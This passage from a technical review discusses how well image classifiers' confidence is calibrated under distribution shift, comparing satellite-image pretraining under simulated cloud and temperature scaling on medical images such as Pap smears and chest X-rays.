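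Pretraining on images from the relevant field does not guarantee good calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* compared networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with ones pretrained on ordinary photographs, keeping their weights fixed and training only a small classifier on top. On clean satellite images, the two groups had similar average ECEs, 0.034 and 0.038. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, on the two datasets where all networks received the same colour channels, the average ECE was 0.44 with satellite pretraining and 0.25 with ordinary photographs. The satellite networks' internal features changed less under cloud, so the classifier stayed confident while its accuracy fell sharply.

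These shifts were artificial, but the results complicate the choice of network. Minderer and colleagues had found that the designs with the best calibration on clean images usually remained the best calibrated under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, however, the ranking by clean ECE was almost unrelated to the ranking under medium cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The best network also depended on the type of shift. A small Swin transformer did best under cloud, with an ECE of 0.09, but under motion blur a larger vision transformer reached 0.04 and the Swin network again had 0.09.

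The two studies also lead to different advice about accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets in a system that can decline to classify doubtful images. One had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total cost for any share of declined images up to 70%. That calculation used ImageNet, where confidence is a useful guide to which images are doubtful. Under the heaviest simulated cloud in *Beyond Accuracy*, the 16 networks averaged only 15% accuracy, whatever their pretraining. They remained confident on nearly all images, so declining the low-confidence ones would have prevented few errors.

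### Medical images

Temperature scaling can work very well on clean medical images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team on cervical cell images, in which temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 85 to 95% for every network design and ensemble size.

The benefit of temperature scaling may not carry over to images from another hospital. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports results for temperatures fitted to each disease on CheXpert X-rays and applied to MIMIC-CXR, the same two datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues used. The ECE did not improve consistently, and the networks became more confident in their wrong predictions.

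The fitted temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence on every image. A temperature of 0.8, for example, turns a confidence of 0.80 into 0.85 whether the prediction is right or wrong. On CheXpert this may have been justified, since most predictions were right. On the new X-rays, more of the extra confidence went to wrong predictions, and a hospital that reviews only predictions below a fixed threshold would have caught fewer of them. Adding texture photographs to the fit would have raised the temperatures, which may be why it helped under shift in the experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues.

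Findings from ImageNet only partly carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections, although more flexible methods had beaten it on ImageNet. A plausible reason is that the validation sets were small, since the breast dataset has only 780 images in total. Temperature scaling helped most on skin lesions, so even on clean images a hospital can't assume it will reduce calibration error as much as it did for cervical cells.
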